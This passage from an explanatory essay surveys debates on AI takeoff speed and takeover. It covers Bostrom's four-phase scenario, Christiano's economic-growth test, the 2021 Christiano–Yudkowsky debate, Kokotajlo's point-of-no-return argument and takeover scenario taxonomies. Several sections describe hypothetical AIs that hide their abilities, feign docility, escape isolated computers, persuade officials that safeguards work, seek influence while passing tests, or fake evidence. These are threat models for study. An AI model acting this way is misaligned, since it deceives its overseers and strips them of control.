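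Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Paul Christiano doubted that a small group would ever get one. In a guest contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. New technologies usually spread before that can happen, because their inventors do better by selling them. Christiano agreed, though, that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could give one project a decisive advantage. His estimate also depends on the budget, since a project with a hundred times more money would need only a 100-fold gain. It is also based on output, and a participant in the discussion pointed out that a project might win by controlling a small but crucial part of the world, such as its armies. The forecaster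 Daniel Kokotajlo has likewise argued that fairly small leads can be enough.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that provided security and otherwise left people alone. It therefore doesn't require an AI takeover, and humans could also lose control without a singleton, as in Yudkowsky's global takeoff.

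Not everyone who could create a singleton does so. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thought it might have been able to dominate the world. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, recommended threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin refused.

Bostrom listed several reasons why people hold back from seizing power, and argued that these reasons might not apply to an AI. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value each additional resource as much as the last. Human conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can take power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single AI with consistent goals does not face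 this risk. An attacker with a big enough technological lead might also lose very little in the attack.

### Takeover in four phases

Bostrom then described how a machine might take over. He asked readers to suppose that it wants power and that no other AI is its equal. His scenario has four phases:

1. *Pre-criticality.* Researchers create a seed AI, but human programmers still do most of the work of improving it.
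2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. An intelligence explosion follows, and the AI ends this phase strongly superintelligent.
3. *Covert preparation.* The AI makes a long-term plan, conceals how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it to the internet, or hacks its way out. It then gathers money, computing power and human helpers.
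4. *Overt implementation.* The AI no longer needs secrecy. It might kill everyone with a weapon that it has already spread around the world. Or it might ignore people and destroy their habitat by covering the Earth with power stations and computers.

Bostrom identified the second phase of takeover in this scenario with the explosive part of takeoff, just after the crossover. By his definition, takeoff ends with that phase, because the AI is then strongly superintelligent, so the length of the takeoff doesn't include the time the AI spends preparing or attacking. Three years of secret preparation could follow a two-day takeoff. Anyone who argues that a fast takeoff would leave people no time to respond must also assume that nobody would detect and stop the AI during that preparation.

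Bostrom had reasons to think nobody would catch a conspiring superintelligence. He listed six "superpowers" it could use against its opponents: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that good at strategy and manipulation would probably be very hard to catch. But the danger then depends on an extremely high level of ability, and an AI that started to conspire before reaching it would be easier to stop.

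The third phase might also take a long time. Bostrom retold a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and tricks someone into mixing the products. The proteins form simple molecular machines, which build better ones. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points to delays from physical experiments, and to the factories, energy supplies and permits that would take years or even decades to arrange. If so, a slow takeover could follow a fast takeoff. But Bostrom also listed routes that need no new technology, such as hijacking politics, manipulating financial markets or hacking existing weapons.

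A fast takeoff helps explain why the AI in the scenario has no equals, but it doesn't explain why the AI wants power. Bostrom argued separately that AIs with very different final goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources, as Miles Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. If designers managed to give an AI goals that ruled out seizing power, the same takeoff would not lead to the last two phases.

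### Davis on intelligence and power

Bostrom argued that slightly better brains had given humans their dominance over other animals, so a machine with a much better mind could dominate humans. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned this connection between intelligence and power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that brains had grown far more during the long period before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be to humans as humans are to mice. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

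Davis was also unimpressed by speed, because a machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can do if its users are willing to wait ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that saving time is a very large advantage. With the millionfold speed-up that Vinge had also imagined, an AI could do 2,700 years of thinking in a day. The institute saw no reason to expect the gap between such an AI and humans to resemble the gap between elephants and mice. This is a good answer to Davis's point about waiting, because people in a conflict can't ask the faster side to wait. But the figure only measures thinking, and the institute acknowledged that having to build equipment such as a giant particle accelerator could still slow the AI down.

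Davis's elephant example shows that a bigger brain doesn't always bring more power, but better planning, persuasion and engineering still might. Humans have smaller brains than elephants and far more power over them, largely because they are better at those things. It's uncertain how much better than humans an AI could get at them. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that intelligence might meet a "wall" as problems become exponentially more complex. Computers might then match humans and have quicker access to knowledge without becoming superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

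Davis and Grace disputed different parts of the argument. If Grace is right, the takeoff may be slower, but the resulting AI could be just as powerful. If Davis is right, an AI could become far more intelligent than humanity in a day and still be unable to overpower humans. Davis nevertheless accepted that a general AI could be dangerous, and had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence.

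## Christiano's slow takeoff, defined by economic growth

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by world output, which economists estimate every year. Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine reaches human level, and people can disagree about when that happens. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If a one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. He expected a slow takeoff and the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

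Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. The current rate is roughly 3 percent.

The four-year period has to finish before the one-year period starts. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has usually also doubled over the four years ending with that year.

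These invented figures show two paths for world output, both starting at 100:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | 100 | 105 | 115 | 130 | 160 | 200 | 270 | 430 | 860 |
| **Fast takeoff** | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 118 | 128 | 148 | 860 |

On the slow path, output more than doubles between year 2 and year 6, from 115 to 270, and doesn't double within a single year until year 8. On the fast path, the most output grows in any four years before the jump is 36 percent, between years 3 and 7. It then rises almost sixfold in a year. People on the fast path get some warning, since growth reaches 16 percent in year 7, but output doesn't double over four years before the jump, as Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires.

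Both economies reach the same size on the same date. The test depends only on how they grow to that size, so it can't be used to predict when AI will transform the world or how long the whole transition will last.

### Weaker AI before stronger AI

Christiano gave two main reasons to expect a slow takeoff. He argued that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that this earlier AI would also transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. He thought AI able to raise growth to about 50 percent a year would come before AI able to raise it to 100 percent, probably by some years.

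For Christiano, a slow takeoff means that AI has larger effects sooner. In year 6 of the table, the slow economy has grown by 170 percent and the fast one by 28 percent. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can imagine the most powerful AI arriving in a fairly ordinary world. Christiano imagined it arriving when the world was already changing rapidly and most people knew that AI was the cause.

His reason for expecting the weaker versions to appear was mostly commercial. He argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum to train an AI that could merely transform the world. The weaker AI would have earned them six months of absurd profits.

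The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement. Christiano thought AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it. He expected AI to eventually double the pace of the whole field of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. This is the hyperbolic pattern described earlier, so his slow takeoff still includes an intelligence explosion, but one that he expected people to see start.

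Human evolution was the most awkward case for Christiano. Chimpanzees have similarly designed brains about a third the size of ours, but far less than a third of our technology. If AI developed in the same way, a slightly worse version would be nearly useless, and growth would stay ordinary until the better version arrived. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it left easy improvements unused. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this with a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. Its sales shoot up when it finally hires salespeople, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early.

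Yudkowsky did not think this was enough, because evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also build reactors. So he argued that some small design changes bring very broad abilities, and that an AI developer might come across one too.

Christiano's reply weakens the analogy, because it gives a good reason why chimpanzees are a poor model of a commercial product. But it doesn't show that useful designs exist at every level between today's AI and superintelligence, and developers can only sell intermediate versions if they can build them.

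### Why a decisive lead is harder to get

Christiano had earlier objected to Bostrom that inventors usually sell new technology before it can make them dominant. *Takeoff Speeds* added that a leading project would face opponents who already had powerful AI. If an AI is strong enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone else could have spent less money, a little earlier, on an AI that gave them a large military advantage. They could use that advantage to take the leader's AI.

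An AI that could defeat every army of 2018 would therefore not be enough to take over, because by the time anyone could build it, armies would have AI almost as good. The weaker systems would affect the balance of power as well as economic growth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether heavy investment would also keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that far surpassed earlier Go programs. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where the best previous work came from individual programmers, because it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little. He expected the AI industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time it mattered, which would leave few big, cheap improvements for one project to find. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's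 if total investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky asked how, in that case, the chipmaker Nvidia could charge what Christiano said was ten times its costs. Christiano guessed that the lead wouldn't last, because Nvidia's market had been too small for others to bother competing, and he predicted that its share price would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became one of the companies that gained most from the AI boom. It is only one company, and it got rich the way Christiano would expect a leader to, by selling its chips widely rather than keeping them. But it shows that a lead can survive for years after its value is widely recognized.

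A more serious difficulty is that Christiano's argument assumes people can control the weaker systems. Yudkowsky objected that it assumes everyone has an obedient version of the most powerful AI they can build. If rival projects have AI that is nearly as strong but misaligned, it won't necessarily protect anyone from the leader. Christiano didn't think gradual progress guaranteed human control, and in his later essay "What failure looks like" he described how people could lose it without a sudden leap.

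### Earlier doublings of world output

If world output has always doubled slowly before doubling much faster, a fast takeoff would have no precedent. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions. It took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, mostly from a dataset the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. For each date, it calculated the number of years, n, that output had taken to double, then checked whether output had already doubled in 4n years or less before that period began. Christiano's test is the same, with n equal to one.

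AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions:

- **4000 to 3000 BC.** Output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- **10,000 to 4000 BC.** Output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000. Farming began during this period, around 9000 BC.

There was nearly a third exception in the Middle Ages. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The rule still held because output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

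The industrial revolution raised economic growth more than anything since farming, but it was a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition because output had already been doubling faster and faster.

The ancient figures are very uncertain. Researchers have to infer world output in 4000 BC, and the dates they have estimates for are often a thousand years or more apart. If the figure for 4000 BC is somewhat too low, output may not have doubled by 3000 BC. The older exception rests on even fewer data points. In the last stretch before 10,000 BC, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. At that rate, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. For output to double in 24,000 years, growth must have been almost twice as fast as the estimates suggest, which is quite possible with data this poor. AI Impacts also warned in May 2020 that its spreadsheet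 was temporarily wrong, and the warning was still there after the last update in September.

A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would probably be the first in 5,000 years. This only weakly supports his view, because there have been very few changes as large as the one he and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Farming and industry are the two most recent that Hanson counted, and farming appears to have been an exception to the pattern of gradual acceleration.

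### The 2021 debate with Yudkowsky

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky typed his reactions to *Takeoff Speeds* into a chat as he read it. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued until after midnight. They disagreed mostly about the years before superintelligence, and little about how powerful it would be.

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries. "Crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" would speed up programming a great deal before anything catastrophic happened. He imagined that closer to superintelligence, Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, AI revenues would probably be in the trillions, and Google and its peers would make up 10 to 20 percent of the American economy.

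Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought AI would have uses in the meantime, but that governments and large organisations would stop most of them from affecting growth. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make almost no difference. Self-driving cars might be technically ready but still waiting for approval when the world ended. These delays wouldn't slow an AI that was trying to take over, because it wouldn't wait for approval.

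Christiano answered that better AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. This seems right for a takeoff lasting many years, since a country that allowed rapid growth would soon have a large advantage over those that didn't. His argument is less convincing if takeoff takes only two or three years, because even a willing government needs time to build power stations.

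Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse AI would have only slightly smaller effects, because a small improvement can push something past a threshold and completely change its effects. He asked where he could find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's value. He said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A nuclear reactor did almost sustain a chain reaction before the first one succeeded, but only an hour before.

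One of these thresholds concerns takeover directly. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and can hide 95 percent of what it does. It will probably do nothing, because the remaining 5 percent would give it away. A slightly better AI that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason to wait. Its ability to hide its actions has improved only a little, but people watching its behaviour would see an obedient system until it attacked.

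Christiano replied that, whatever the dangerous AI did, earlier systems could have done almost the same thing. If it can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and that system would have been the one to take off. This argument makes a takeoff that begins at enormous speed hard to believe, as long as progress is continuous and somebody runs the earlier system. Christiano accepted the second condition. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

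Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone would have built the earlier system. Many inventions begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, because investors don't know which path will work. People spent far more on other ways of travelling than on the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Similarly, the world could spend a trillion dollars on AI and almost nothing on the method that led to superintelligence. He thought Christiano was assuming that there would be no such overlooked methods, and that competitors would already have followed every profitable path.

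Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe, and he suggested betting on that. Yudkowsky agreed that growth of this size, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, but Yudkowsky could win the bet only after the world had ended. They also discussed Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had recently released. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

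Events since then fit parts of both accounts. AI has become very useful to programmers and does a large share of the research at OpenAI, and this has happened before superintelligence, as Christiano expected. But world output is still growing at roughly its old rate. There is plenty of time for a four-year doubling if superintelligence is many years away, but not if it is three years away and quickly transforms production. In that case, the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test.

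### "Faster progress" and the meaning of "slow"

Christiano titled one section of his essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress", which Yudkowsky called disingenuous. Counting from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have its large effects later than people who expect a fast one do. They expect those effects earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which the two groups date differently.

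The table of invented figures builds in Christiano's assumption by having both economies reach 860 in year 8. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws the two curves in the same way and concludes that a slow takeoff is in a sense always the faster one, because its curve is higher at every point. But if the jump on the fast path came in year 4, the fast economy would reach 860 while the slow one was still at 160. Yudkowsky thought this picture was correct, with the slow curve starting to rise shortly before the fast one peaks and reaching its own peak later.

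Both are right about the comparison they have in mind. Christiano's phrase is accurate if one fixes the date of superintelligence and asks what the world looks like shortly before it. But someone who expects a slow takeoff need not expect big changes sooner than someone who expects a fast one.

Yudkowsky also said that Christiano had misdescribed the fast view as growth going from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent. Yudkowsky didn't expect growth ever to reach 3,000 percent, because there would be no human economy left by then. He would argue for a fast takeoff by Christiano's test only if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a doubling of output.

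Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, had a more practical complaint about the word "slow". For a long time he had assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more years. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, he argues that policymakers new to the subject will make the same mistake and believe they have more time than they do. He suspects that Christiano's kind of takeoff would usually take less time than a sudden jump, because AI would help build better AI all the way along instead of contributing little to AI research until near the end.

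Arnold proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and would also accept "soft" and "hard". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would be accurate, but he thinks they have too many syllables to stay in use. A reader who sympathised with him replied that they had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the curve, so Christiano's usage seemed natural to them. They would prefer a phrase that states the prediction, such as "slow doubling before faster doubling". Their reply somewhat supports Arnold, since the two of them had understood "fast" differently for years on the same forum.

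But "smooth" has its own problem. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a perfectly smooth takeoff can still be fast by Christiano's test. AI might improve steadily but make up so little of the economy that its growth hardly shows until just before it takes over.

A reply under the post, evidently from Christiano, gives a simple example. Suppose AI can do exactly the same work as humans, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 0.01, so the total grew from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, very slightly less than a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff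 is slow.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 0.5, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total grows by about half, or by about two-thirds if human output grows 3 percent a year. Both are less than a doubling, so this takeoff is fast. Neither curve has a jump, and people living through them might not notice much difference between the two.

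Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance. In the reply he raised this to between 40 and 50 percent, but put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10 percent. Most of the increase came from cases near the line between fast and slow takeoff, so his forecast of what would happen changed less than the increase suggests.

He also said the real takeoff might be slower than in the simple case because humans and AI may produce more together than separately, for example if AI is good at short tasks and people are still needed for long ones. Weak AI would then raise output well before it could replace anyone. Another reader thought this would matter very little, because the human part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job instantly, the job still takes an hour, and companies will have a strong reason to automate that hour too. But cutting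 a job from ten hours to one would already be a tenfold gain, so the objection holds only if full automation follows soon afterwards.

### Kokotajlo and the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents, came to think that economic growth was the wrong thing to measure. He cared about the *point of no return*, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This might come long before any visible disaster. If a misaligned AI will eventually take over and nobody can now prevent it, the point of no return has already passed.

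Growth and the point of no return would both be results of better AI, but different abilities might cause them, after different delays. Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the point of no return could come first:

- **Cost.** An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers. A political faction might still find it worth the money as a strategist.
- **Delay.** To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, test them and build factories. Conquest can be quicker. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
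- **Persuasion.** A misaligned AI may not need to overthrow anyone at first. It might only have to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid.
- **Secrecy.** In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so it would add little to world output.

Kokotajlo also used a historical example to argue that a decisive shift in power could come well before a visible change in growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. But the industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

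Christiano disputed the history because he thought growth was already taking off while the empires were expanding. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76 percent from 1700 to 1820, and even the first of these rates was high by ancient standards. Kokotajlo partly accepted this and said the example supported his argument less than he had thought. Christiano's population figures are a reasonable guide to output because the two rose together for most of history.

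Christiano also replied that companies can put new AI to use much faster than older inventions, so a useful system might start to raise output in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo didn't find this persuasive enough to change his mind. The reply is strongest for software, which a company can deploy to millions of customers in a day, and much weaker for anything that needs new machinery.

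Kokotajlo suggested judging takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return. A takeoff is slower, on his account, if smaller failures give people a chance to learn, if there are many different kinds of AI, if the public is worried about the risk, if progress is spread among many projects, and if the world has already become strange. He admitted that this was far less precise than Christiano's test. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the public was worried enough. He still preferred his definition because he thought it described something more important.

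He didn't claim to have shown that the point of no return must come before faster growth. It could also come at the same time, or years later. He was mainly warning anyone who expects to use growth figures to decide when to act.

In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions its country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it can't do much for the economy. But it is good at predicting human behaviour, and it persuades officials that their safeguards are sufficient. Over the following years the AI gets cheaper, and world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's test correctly classifies this as a slow takeoff, but humans lost their last chance to keep control before the four-year doubling began.

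## AI takeover after gradual progress

### Christiano's two stories

Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, but he did not think gradual progress would keep people in charge. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two other scenarios that begin after AI has spread through the economy. In one, AI pursues goals that people can measure at the expense of what they care about. In the other, some AI systems learn to seek influence.

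The first story depends on a limit of trial and error. A campaign can test many messages to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure success at that. Christiano thought machine learning would make people much better at the first kind of task than at the second. An automated police force might reduce reported crime by preventing crimes, but it might also do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Companies would increase their profits, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

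People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano expected this to work for a while, until the system became too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, which would have measurable goals of its own. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong, and most people might never agree that they had lost control. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and it is close to what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

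On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not simply change course later. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees could stop them from taking it back.

In the second story, developers train AI by trying a huge number of variations on a system and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, so that developers trust and deploy it. Its test results may therefore look just like those of a system that pursues the goals its developers intended. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is very specific, which suggests that influence-seekers would be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might produce one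 with roughly the right goal before the system is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

At first such systems would gain influence by being useful. A few might misbehave early, for example an automated company that disappears with the money. If people dealt well with these small failures, they might never experience a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more. Eventually they would depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if a large number failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack might trigger the breakdown. A few systems would stop doing their jobs, the disruption would spread to others, and people would then be unable to get rid of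 the systems that remained. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", but he also described a bloodless version in which generals give an order and their automated army ignores it.

Carl Shulman complained in a comment that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking these futures contained no robot armies. An article in Vox had described the first story as one of human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman pointed out that every effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have overwhelming military force. Kokotajlo later suggested rereading the second story and asking what its phrase "correlated automation failure" was a euphemism for. The army that ignores its generals supports Shulman and Kokotajlo's reading. A transfer of power could be peaceful either because people had agreed to it or because they had no chance of winning a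 fight.

Christiano still called a fast takeoff a key risk factor. If takeoff were fast enough, AI would not have time to spread through the economy, and events would look more like the usual picture of AI catastrophe. He thought the basic problems would be the same but would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. In both cases, they happen because developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what they want.

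### Kokotajlo on small leads

Christiano's stories involve many AI systems, and he had argued that gradual progress would make it hard for any one project to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that a single project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world. A project with that ability might choose not to use it.

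His argument has four steps:

1. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If change is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months) is worth as much.
3. A project could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined.
4. Leaks, spies and the need for money would not close the gap in time.

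For the first step, Kokotajlo used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

These examples are fairly convincing about who would win a battle, but conquest is harder because the winner has to occupy territory and keep its army supplied. They also imagine a whole country going back in time, while an AI project is more like a company. A reader asked whether a company that travelled back 30 years could gain the same advantage. Christiano accepted that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined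 a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

The second step assumes that everything relevant to conquest speeds up together. Suppose AI designs weapons 100 times faster than people did, but factories still need two years to produce them. A four-month lead then gives the leader better designs but not a better army. The same lead would matter much more in hacking or persuasion, which need little new equipment.

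The third step answers the common objection that no project can outpace the rest of the world. If the world's AI projects have published 900 ideas, a leading project with 100 secret ideas can use 1,000, while its nearest rival, with 80 secret ideas, can use only 980. The leader is ahead even though it found a small fraction of the total. Having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, so Kokotajlo expected the gap to grow.

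Kokotajlo then had to explain why the project's secrets wouldn't leak. England had passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought a single AI project would leak much less than an entire economy. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own. The bomb example is weak evidence about AI, because someone who steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, while someone who steals an AI model needs only computers to run it. On funding, Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying.

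He also makes an arithmetic mistake. In his example, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he said would equal 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It reaches the 30-year threshold only if change is at least 60 times faster, which is in the upper part of the range he assumed.

Everyone else could try to stop the leader by forming a coalition, sharing their discoveries and keeping them from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo. In his view, AI progress comes largely from a few exceptional people talking face to face, while an economy depends on the actions of millions. He added that a successful coalition could count as one large project, so one project would still have a decisive advantage. This second reply is partly about a different question,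 because if most of the world's AI companies and governments belong to the coalition, its victory is very different from a takeover by one company. Kokotajlo was right, though, that only a few people might control the coalition.

Christiano disputed the first reply too. He thought AI progress depended more on computing power, energy, data and other software than on a few brilliant people. He argued that a project that sold nothing would earn less than its competitors and fall behind in all of these. The other projects would not need a formal alliance, because they could trade with one another as companies do now. Kokotajlo answered that investors might support a secretive project for several years, and that one company can keep its secrets more easily than the rest of the world can keep secrets from it. Another reader suggested that the leader could sell the use of its AI without revealing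 how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This seems the best answer to Christiano's point about money, since the leader could earn revenue and keep most of its lead.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more basic mistake, which none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the lead shrinks to about five weeks unless the leader's advantage in ideas also grows tenfold.

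If both projects relied entirely on their own discoveries, the leader's advantage would grow large enough for a takeover. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

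Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely a single winner becomes. He still thought a gradual takeoff could produce one. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to win. His 2019 estimate of 30 percent or more should carry little weight, because it came from the argument he withdrew.

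### Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios

By 2021 there were enough of these stories that Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, who both worked on AI risk, tried to sort them. They defined an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems make "the most consequential decisions about the future" and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. The definition leaves open how fast this happens, how many AI systems are involved and whether anyone resists. It excludes scenarios in which people use obedient AI to take over the world.

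They distinguished the scenarios by three variables:

- **Speed.** Does AI ability jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest? This is the difference between discontinuous and continuous takeoff, so it doesn't correspond to Bostrom's categories, which depend on duration.
- **One system or many.** Does a single AI end up in control, or do many?
- **Kind of misalignment.** In *outer* misalignment, developers train an AI to pursue the wrong goal and it learns that goal. In *inner* misalignment, the AI learns a different goal from the one that its training rewarded.

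Two of their seven scenarios come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who called them the "flash economy" and the "production web". Three come from Christiano, including "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which he wrote after *What failure looks like*.

| Scenario | Speed | AIs in control | Misalignment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain in a box** | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | One AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over |
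| **Flash economy** | Sudden, over months | Many | Outer | AIs take over whole industries, divide up the Earth and use up what people need to live |
| **What failure looks like, part 1** | Gradual | Many | Outer | AIs pursue measurable goals, and human influence fades |
| **Another (outer) alignment failure story** | Gradual | Many | Outer | AIs learn to make the world look good to people, and eventually fake the evidence |
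| **Production web** | Gradual | Many | Outer | AI-run companies maximise output until people can't survive |
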